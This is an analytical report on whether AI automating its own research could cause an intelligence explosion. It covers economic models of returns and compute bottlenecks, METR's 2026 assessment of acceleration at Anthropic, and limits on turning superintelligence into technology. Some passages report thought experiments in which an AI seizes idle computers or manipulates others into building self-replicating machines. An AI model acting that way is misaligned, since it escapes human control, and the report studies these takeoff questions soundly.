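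The data have worse problems. Counting only papers on language misses ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections" inspired by work on computer vision. If effort in the uncounted fields grew more slowly than in the counted ones, the true r is higher than the estimate. But companies made all this progress while rapidly adding chips, and some innovations, including the Transformer, help much more at large scale than at small. Some of the gains attributed to software may therefore have needed more hardware, in which case r on a fixed stock of chips would be lower.

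Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, using OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. Each year the company's spending on computing power rose about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software for language models became about three times as efficient. If computing power counts for two-thirds of research effort, roughly its share of the budget, total effort rose 3.2-fold a year, which gives an r of about 0.96. The method avoids counting papers, but it leaves out everything OpenAI learned from outsiders.

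The choice of method matters less than whether computing power can grow. All these estimates come from periods when computing power and the number of researchers both grew, but in a software-driven explosion only the number of researchers grows. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort and can't increase, the loop gets only a third of the benefit, and Ho and Whitfill conclude that r should be divided by three. This puts all their estimates below 1. Chan and colleagues use the undivided figures and treat computing power as a separate friction, so their range of 1.2 to 1.9 should persuade only someone who already thinks AI researchers can make do with the chips they have.

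### Can researchers make do with fewer experiments?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. A company with too few chips might compensate by thinking harder about which experiments to run. σ is above 1 if that works well, and below 1 if researchers are nearly useless without chips to run their experiments on. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what a software-driven explosion requires in each case, assuming AI can fully replace human researchers and the stock of chips is fixed.

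| Elasticity σ | Effect of adding AI researchers without adding chips | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Effort can grow almost in proportion to their number | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Effort grows without limit, but more slowly | r times labour's share of research effort above 1 |
| Below 1 | Effort rises towards a fixed ceiling | β below 0, so ideas get easier to find as software improves |

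Ho and Whitfill's division by three is the middle case. The last case nearly rules out an explosion, because one would require ideas to get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone could have started an explosion.

A ceiling on research effort still leaves room for a large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought gives the example of an elasticity (σ) of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of godlike AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. That would be a decade of progress in four months, as long as new ideas didn't become much harder to find. The ceiling depends heavily on σ, though. If computing power and labour have equal weight in the standard formula, the maximum speed-up is 32-fold when σ is 0.83 but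 only twofold when σ is 0.5.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024, using 27 firm-years of data. If computing power gets cheaper relative to salaries and companies respond by buying much more of it per employee, it is probably a good substitute for employees. This method gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, well above the threshold.

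A second version of the estimate changes only the measure of research computing power. It counts how many near-frontier experiments that computing power could run, because researchers may need to test ideas at close to the scale of the largest models, and those models keep growing. This version puts σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

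The two versions give different results because, relative to researchers' rising wages, computation became much cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive, since the largest models were growing so fast. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If computing is priced per unit of computation, they spent a larger share on it as its price fell, which means they were treating it as a substitute for other inputs. If it is priced per near-frontier experiment, they spent a larger share on it as its price rose, so they presumably can't do without it.

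The data are too weak to choose between the versions. The authors based their estimates of research computing power on one press report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this assumes that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, so they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. A wrong ratio would not affect the result if it had been equally wrong every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

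The main question is whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Researchers already use "scaling laws", regular relationships between a model's size and its performance, to extrapolate from very small training runs, and AI might learn to do this better. But Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports University of Chicago research which found that the algorithms that help most at scale also need the most computing power to find and validate. If that is right, the pessimistic version of the model is closer to the truth.

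Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that more efficient software could solve the problem by reducing the compute each experiment needs, as better algorithms have done for experiments and training runs in the past. This helps only if experiments can stay the same size. If they have to keep pace with the frontier, the same improvement also makes the frontier model effectively larger, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

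### More researchers or better ones

The growth equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, separates improvements in efficiency from improvements in capability. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

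An explosion in this model requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that still need people limit the pace of the whole project. If only capability improves, AI can do more and more of the tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so the research workforce doesn't grow.

Capability is hard to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli instead uses the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates from the human completion times of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He attributes a little under half of the horizon's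 growth to software and the rest to more computing power. These figures give returns of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold of 1.

The returns for efficiency are only 1.07, because the computing power needed for a fixed performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Both estimates of returns are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He says this isn't the probability of an explosion.

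The simulation does show where better data would help. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the draws, and knowing its rate of improvement would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the calculation. The simulation combines estimates of that rate ranging from 9% a year to more than threefold a year. The lowest estimate counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, which may be the relevant kind if the chips are fixed.

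Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Accounting for it would make an explosion less likely. The model also can't represent AI that is much better than the best humans at choosing which ideas to pursue, except as a gain in efficiency on that task. Such judgement would make an explosion more likely, and it could also reduce the number of experiments needed.

In a model of the whole economy, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that the loop can accelerate even if people keep doing some tasks for years, as long as the number of those tasks shrinks quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe what happens if that number stops shrinking. They expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts", each ending when AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding. For example, AI may rapidly improve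 one part of the training process, such as the low-level code that runs on the chips, but if that code already reaches 50% of its possible efficiency, it can only become twice as good. A company in the middle of a spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

### The time for one round

A frontier training run can take three months or more, and AI researchers can't use the new model until it is finished. To get around this delay, they can keep improving an existing model through further training, or develop more efficient methods that reach the same level in a shorter run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much either approach can achieve.

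AI improves in steps, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time. The paper shows that this time matters more than the earlier equations imply, because they treat improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. If the generation time has a minimum, as in the earlier example of the chip factory, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gain in each round. It can do so only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into that time.

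Progress could still be very fast without becoming infinite. If every round took a month and doubled the quality of the software, the software would be 4,096 times better after a year. If each round also brought a larger percentage gain than the last, growth would be faster than any exponential but still never reach infinity. Ord therefore thinks an explosion is more likely to involve very rapid growth than a mathematical singularity.

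He finds one sequence plausible. At first, AI progress is exponential at a rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over the research, the rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. The rounds then reach a minimum length set by training and experiments, and growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate. Finally, growth levels off as the software approaches some limit, perhaps one well short of the best possible intelligence. If this is right, the length of takeoff depends on how many rounds separate AGI from superintelligence and how short each can become. Ten rounds of at least a month each would take at least ten months, even with perfect AI researchers.

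Ord also warns against inferring too much from a short period of acceleration. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the usual equation, a rising growth rate leads to infinity at a fixed date, but this pattern could continue for ever without reaching infinity. An observer can't tell from a few months of data which kind of growth is happening.

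### If the loop is too weak to sustain itself

The r test assumes that a given percentage gain in software quality produces the same percentage gain in research labour. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption and multiply three numbers: the returns to research effort (r), the percentage by which research effort rises when capabilities rise by 1%, and the percentage by which capabilities rise when software efficiency rises by 1%. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. For example, if r is 1.4 and the other two numbers multiply to 0.7, the product is 0.98, so the loop is still too weak.

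Their rough calibration suggests that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by 15%. The recent figure was about 9% and rising. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of them call the calibration very loose and say that the most uncertain link is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models improve. They couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because they found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks.

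A loop below the threshold for an explosion can still produce a burst of progress, because replacing human researchers with AI is a large one-off gain. Suppose that r is 0.8, that difficulty rises in proportion to the level reached, and that computing power is fixed and accounts for two-thirds of research effort. Software is doubling every six months when automation suddenly multiplies research labour by a thousand. Progress immediately becomes about six times faster, then slows as ideas get harder to find. After about ten months, progress is back to its old pace and the software is twelve times better. That gain would otherwise have taken about 22 months, so automation has saved about a year.

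Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress: about 50% for software alone, about 65% for a loop in which AI designs better chips, and about 80% for one in which AI and robots produce more chips. The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest, because they depend on factories. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research together with only 5% automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Their result depends on higher output funding more research, so it describes a takeoff lasting years. A takeoff lasting months would require the software loop to sustain acceleration by itself.

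These models mostly describe how many AI researchers a company's chips can run, but superintelligence depends on how good those researchers are. Ord calls the process they describe a labour explosion. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. More efficient training lets a company build a more capable model with the same chips, but nobody knows how much more capable, or how many doublings of efficiency it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence.

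The extra capability might also be uneven. AI can improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, which include much of AI research, programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress on these tasks is enough to keep the software loop accelerating, even if AI's broader abilities don't accelerate with it. AI could then become far better than any human at making AI more efficient but still be worse than a good biologist at deciding which experiment to run next.

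## How much AI was speeding up its own development by late 2026

Only data from inside an AI company can show whether the feedback loop has already begun, and until late 2026 nearly all of that data came from the companies themselves. Then METR, the group that measures time horizons, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for signs that AI was speeding up AI research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Google had reported no significant speed-up a month earlier, and both findings may be correct.

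### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

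METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bases its main estimate on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR limits the finding to well-specified tasks and says it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

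Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure drops to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, which could hide some of its progress.

The result also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the public models alone would fit a simpler account, in which Anthropic made a one-time gain with Claude Mythos, its largest family of models, and otherwise progressed at its old pace. The internal models make that account hard to defend. Progress may still have both jumped and sped up. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay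 (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits the data quite well.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have added about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and if it rose only to 1.4, about 0.3 of the 0.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power didn't cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when it began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

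Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that METR's reasons for crediting AI are also missing. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

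Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. Its safety policy includes a threshold for progress twice as fast as the fastest pace it had sustained before AI contributed much. The risk report it published in August said AI was speeding up progress significantly, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), an unpublished version gave a central estimate only slightly under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The uncertainty is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

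### A late arrival of reasoning training

The best rival explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts by a pseudonymous writer. Progress across the industry sped up once before, in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through problems at length. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, finds that the best scores have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

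Most of that earlier acceleration was at OpenAI. Anthropic's trend stayed linear in 2024 and then steepened by a similar amount in late 2025. Nobody credits coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. So the acceleration METR found may have come from large-scale reasoning training, which benefited Anthropic a year later than OpenAI.

This would explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes all developers. However, METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Late adoption of a technique should steepen the trend in scores only once, whereas AI should steepen it again as the AI improves, unless the research gets harder just as fast. One year of scores is too little to distinguish between the two explanations.

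### Google's steady line

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

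In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to contradict this. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). But AI can be a major factor in the gains without making them any faster, because ideas get harder to find and a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep its pace steady. The interview also came weeks after the safety report and may have reflected newer work.

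Google's and METR's findings are about different companies, which may differ in the quality of their internal models and in how much research they delegate to those models. If Anthropic was catching up in reasoning training, there is no reason to expect the same bend at Google. The findings also use different indexes, and Google was judging the whole research process, while METR's number describes scores on well-specified tasks.

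A modest speed-up at Google would be hard to detect, though a doubling that lasted a year would very likely show up in its data. On Epoch AI's public index, a 15% faster pace adds about two points in a year, while the range of uncertainty around a single model's score is three to five points wide.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November 2026. A language model is first trained to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity expresses the same information on another scale. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4 and a loss of log 4.

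OpenAI released the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, the probability a model typically gave to the right token grew by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

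AI might have caused this, but OpenAI may just have been catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. According to gw, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

A rough calculation supports gw's explanation. Loss fell by 0.022 a year in the four years before the break, or about 0.09 in total. If nearly all of that fall came in the first two years, at 0.044 a year, and progress then stalled, the two lost years would have left OpenAI about 0.09 behind. Recovering that, plus nine months of ordinary progress at 0.044 a year, would lower loss by about 0.12, the same as nine months at the new rate of 0.156 a year. If this explanation is right, the curve should soon flatten again.

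OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. That prediction is about later work, so it gives little reason to credit AI for the fall in 2026.

Loss is useful because researchers can compute it the same way for every model and use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. At the industry's rate of 14 points a year, that gap is more than a year and a half of progress that loss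 doesn't measure. Researchers also have no known rate for converting loss into capability, so a sevenfold faster fall in loss could mean much less than sevenfold faster progress.

### From code to capability

Companies often begin announcements with the share of their code that AI writes. In mid-2026, Tom's Hardware reported Anthropic's figures, which were that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If an engineer writes as much code as before and AI adds seven times that amount, AI's share is 87.5%, but the engineer hasn't saved any time, and whether research goes faster depends on what the extra code is for.

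The time AI saves each researcher is a better measure, but harder to obtain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain strictly. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up in exchange for its technical staff doing four hours of work every hour, including in meetings. The essay calls a gain that large very unlikely.

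Randomised trials of AI tools have become difficult to run. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. A second trial produced unreliable data, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). METR has since tried comparing one AI with another. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a small pilot on one task with a clear score, which is the kind of task AI is best at.

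Other estimates rely on what people report or on economic models. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI tools made them a median of three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR (2026) judged an Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence because of its framing, small sample and coarse answer options. Using the eightfold rise in code, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output if the new code is as good as the old, though others at METR disagree.

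Even when AI really does save people time, AI progress speeds up by less than that saving suggests. In an example with made-up numbers, AI writes 90% of the code and cuts the time people spend coding by 90%.

| Quantity | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's speed | Coding used to take 40% of working time | 1.56 times as fast |
| Software progress | Labour and computing power for experiments matter equally | 1.25 times as fast |
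| Overall AI progress | Half of it comes from software, half from more training computing power | 1.12 times as fast |

If AI writes nine-tenths of the code, the 40% of the job spent coding shrinks to 4%, while the other 60% takes as long as ever. The whole job then goes 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56, times as fast. Labour has only half the weight, so we take the square root, which is 1.25. Averaging 1.25 with 1 makes progress about 12% faster. Google's report describes roughly this situation.

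Working backwards, Cotra estimates that for AI to double overall progress, software has to improve roughly two to three times as fast, which requires a four- to ninefold increase in research labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the increase might have to be about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold, which is consistent with that estimate. Their figure is far above what METR's survey found, though not all of the survey's respondents had Anthropic's internal models. If the true increase at Anthropic were only twofold, the same model would give overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, and most of METR's 1.9 would need another explanation.

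Benchmarks may also overstate how fast real capability is improving, since most consist of the checkable tasks at which AI improves fastest. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures accelerated when reasoning models arrived. The fourth gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It didn't accelerate, possibly because developers hadn't trained models for those conditions.

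METR's capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included more tasks that need judgement. Models continued to improve exponentially on checkable work. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is closer to these tasks than to making a script run faster. In Anthropic's internal test of speeding up training code, the speedup rose from about threefold to 52-fold in eleven months, while the company's overall pace about doubled over roughly the same period.

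### From a doubling to a runaway

If AI development ran at a constant twice its old pace, takeoff would be shorter but not explosive. A transition from AGI to superintelligence that would have taken ten years at the old pace would take five. If the pace instead started at double and doubled again every year, the first year would bring two years' worth of progress, the second would bring four, and the first half of the third would bring the remaining four, so the transition would take two and a half years.

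Cotra considers further compounding a reasonable default, because better AI should speed up researchers even more. But by her own calculation, progress would slow again if AI's contribution levelled off at tenfold. The doubling could then be one of the temporary growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

METR's result is evidence against the most pessimistic view of computing bottlenecks, in which unlimited AI labour could at most double the pace of software research. If AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, it has probably already more than doubled the pace there. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. The most useful new evidence would be a second increase in the pace that happens without faster growth in computing power and appears both on tasks a computer can check and on tasks that need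 judgement.

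## From better thinking to new technology

A superintelligence could probably design new drugs, materials and engines faster than people could read the designs. Someone would still have to build and test most of them, and many tests would take as long as they do now. How soon new technology follows superintelligence therefore depends on how much of the time spent on invention goes to thinking rather than waiting for results.

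### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve scientific problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he imagined a smarter-than-human AI appearing on 12 February 2045 and said that "not much" would happen the next day. He was responding to a scenario in which an AI takes over the internet's idle computers within hours, solves protein folding a few hours later, and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that, once mixed, assemble themselves into a machine for building nanotechnology.

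Kelly objected that nobody can discover how cells age by reading everything scientists have published, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Collecting them requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years however clever the experimenter is. He wrote that even physicists a thousand times as smart as today's would "know nothing new" about subatomic particles without a collider.

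This is a good objection to the claim that new technology will arrive within days of superintelligence, but a weaker one if the claim is years. Kelly himself expected AI to speed up science. He didn't estimate by how much, which matters a great deal because even a fivefold speed-up would bring fifty years of ordinary progress in ten.

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, is far more optimistic but takes the same obstacles seriously. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He lists five things that would limit what they could achieve. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells take time to divide and chemicals take time to react. The second is missing data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but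 too few measurements to choose between them. The third is that some systems are so chaotic that more intelligence barely helps to predict them. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend it by only about twenty days. The fourth is human rules and habits, such as the clinical trials required for new drugs, and the fifth is the laws of physics.

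Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. It might use cells in a dish to learn what now requires experiments on live animals, or design an instrument to collect missing data. Extra intelligence would then achieve more in the tenth year than in the first.

### When only part of the work gets faster

Suppose that thinking takes up a share p of a project's total time, that AI makes the thinking s times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. Then:

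total speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Thorstad's example of a bottleneck is the case where p is 0.9 and s has no limit.

A ten-year project might consist of seven years of thinking and three of waiting for experiments, so the share spent thinking is p = 0.7. If AI thinks 1,000 times as fast as people, the seven years shrink to about two and a half days. The experiments still take three years, so the whole project goes about 3.3 times as fast (1/(0.3 + 0.0007) ≈ 3.3).

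| Share of time spent thinking (p) | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times as fast | If 1,000 times as fast | If instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

At p = 0.7, most of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed, and a further hundredfold increase adds little. On these numbers, a superintelligence would finish projects hardly any sooner than an ordinary AGI that thinks ten times as fast as people, unless its greater intelligence meant it needed fewer experiments.

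### Learning more from each observation

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky used a story to argue that a far better mind would need far less data than people do. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have received about four million bits, which seem to form a picture. A second picture arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that. By then, scientists have worked out much of the physics of the five-dimensional universe in the pictures. The pictures turn out to be frames of a video from very slow aliens, and humanity has had a decade to study each frame.

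Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist called this passage wrong, or at least misleading.

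The video of the falling apple gives no reason to prefer general relativity to Newton's theory, because their predictions differ by too little for a webcam to detect. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by roughly one part in a billion, or about a nanometre over a one-metre fall. One pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre, a million times as much.

Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be one candidate, perhaps not the leading one, and that may be true of a mind that can search all the simple theories. But choosing between candidates requires an observation for which their predictions differ. For general relativity, one such observation was a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had noticed decades before Einstein explained it. Another was the bending of starlight near the Sun, which astronomers had to wait for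 a 1919 eclipse to observe.

Yudkowsky accepted the principle, writing that a bit of data can't convey information about something it isn't correlated with. A superintelligence could probably learn much more from existing data on ageing cells than biologists have, but how much more depends on what those data contain.

Even the humans in Yudkowsky's story, who think about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens, have to wait at the end. They eventually trick an alien into mixing some vials that came in the post, and the contents assemble into tiny machines, which build better ones. From the aliens' first attempts at conversation to the machines takes three alien days, or half a billion years for the humans. The three days reflect Yudkowsky's assumption that the task would need very little physical work, which Kelly disputes.

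### Fewer, parallel and simulated experiments

AI could raise p, the share of a project that faster thinking speeds up. Suppose the three years of waiting in the ten-year project consist of twelve three-month experiments, run one after another. If AI chooses experiments so well that six are enough, the wait falls to eighteen months, and the project becomes 6.6 times as fast instead of 3.3. If laboratories can run the six in two batches of three, the wait falls to six months and the speed-up rises to about 20. If a good simulation replaces one of the batches, the wait falls to three months and the project becomes about 39 times as fast. Together, these changes effectively raise p from 0.7 to about 0.975 without making the AI think any faster.

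Experiments are easy to run side by side only if none of them has to be planned around another's result. When one does, laboratories can run the follow-up experiments for every possible result at the same time. Suppose a project needs six experiments in a row, each taking three months and having two possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different next experiment. Trying every path at once takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32, or 63, experiments. All the results arrive after three months instead of eighteen, but the laboratories do more than ten times as many experiments. This method fails if an experiment needs the physical product of the one before, such as a new alloy or a second generation of mice.

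Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that simulations can't remove the wait either. He wrote that a simulation runs faster than the thing it represents only because it leaves something out, and that a model of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. Researchers also need real experiments to check the model. He is right, but leaving things out is often harmless. Astronomers can compute centuries of eclipses in seconds while ignoring almost everything about the Moon except its size, mass and motion. Biology is harder to simulate because nobody yet knows which details of a cell are safe to ignore.

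DeepMind's AlphaFold shows how much laboratory work a model can save once the data exist. It has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, compare to millions of researcher-years of experimental work. It learned to do this from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined over about half a century. Solving protein folding was one step in the scenario Kelly rejected, so AlphaFold's success is evidence against his view, though its dependence on decades of laboratory data supports it.

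### A century in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, both of Forethought, think AI will more likely than not bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To convey the pace, they imagine the hundred years after 1925 compressed into one decade. In that decade, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, engineers test the first atomic bomb about 200 days later, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929.

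Their argument compares the growth of human research effort, about 4% a year, with that of AI research effort, at least 25-fold a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who could make the same contribution. To get the 25-fold figure, they multiply a 2.5-fold annual increase in the computing power available to run models by a tenfold annual increase in how efficiently models run. While AI does little of the world's research, its growth hardly affects the total. Once AI contributes as much as humans do, the total begins to grow almost as fast as AI's contribution.

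MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, based on annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. Doubling times give a better sense of the gap, at about two and a half months for AI effort and eighteen years for human effort.

They estimate that making a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the ten years, or roughly double every year. A simplified version of their model shows where such a number comes from. It assumes that ideas get harder to find, so progress stays steady only if research effort grows by 4% a year. Over a hundred years, that effort adds up to about 1,240 times the first year's effort. If effort instead doubles every year, ten years add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512, or 1,023 times the first year's effort, which is nearly enough.

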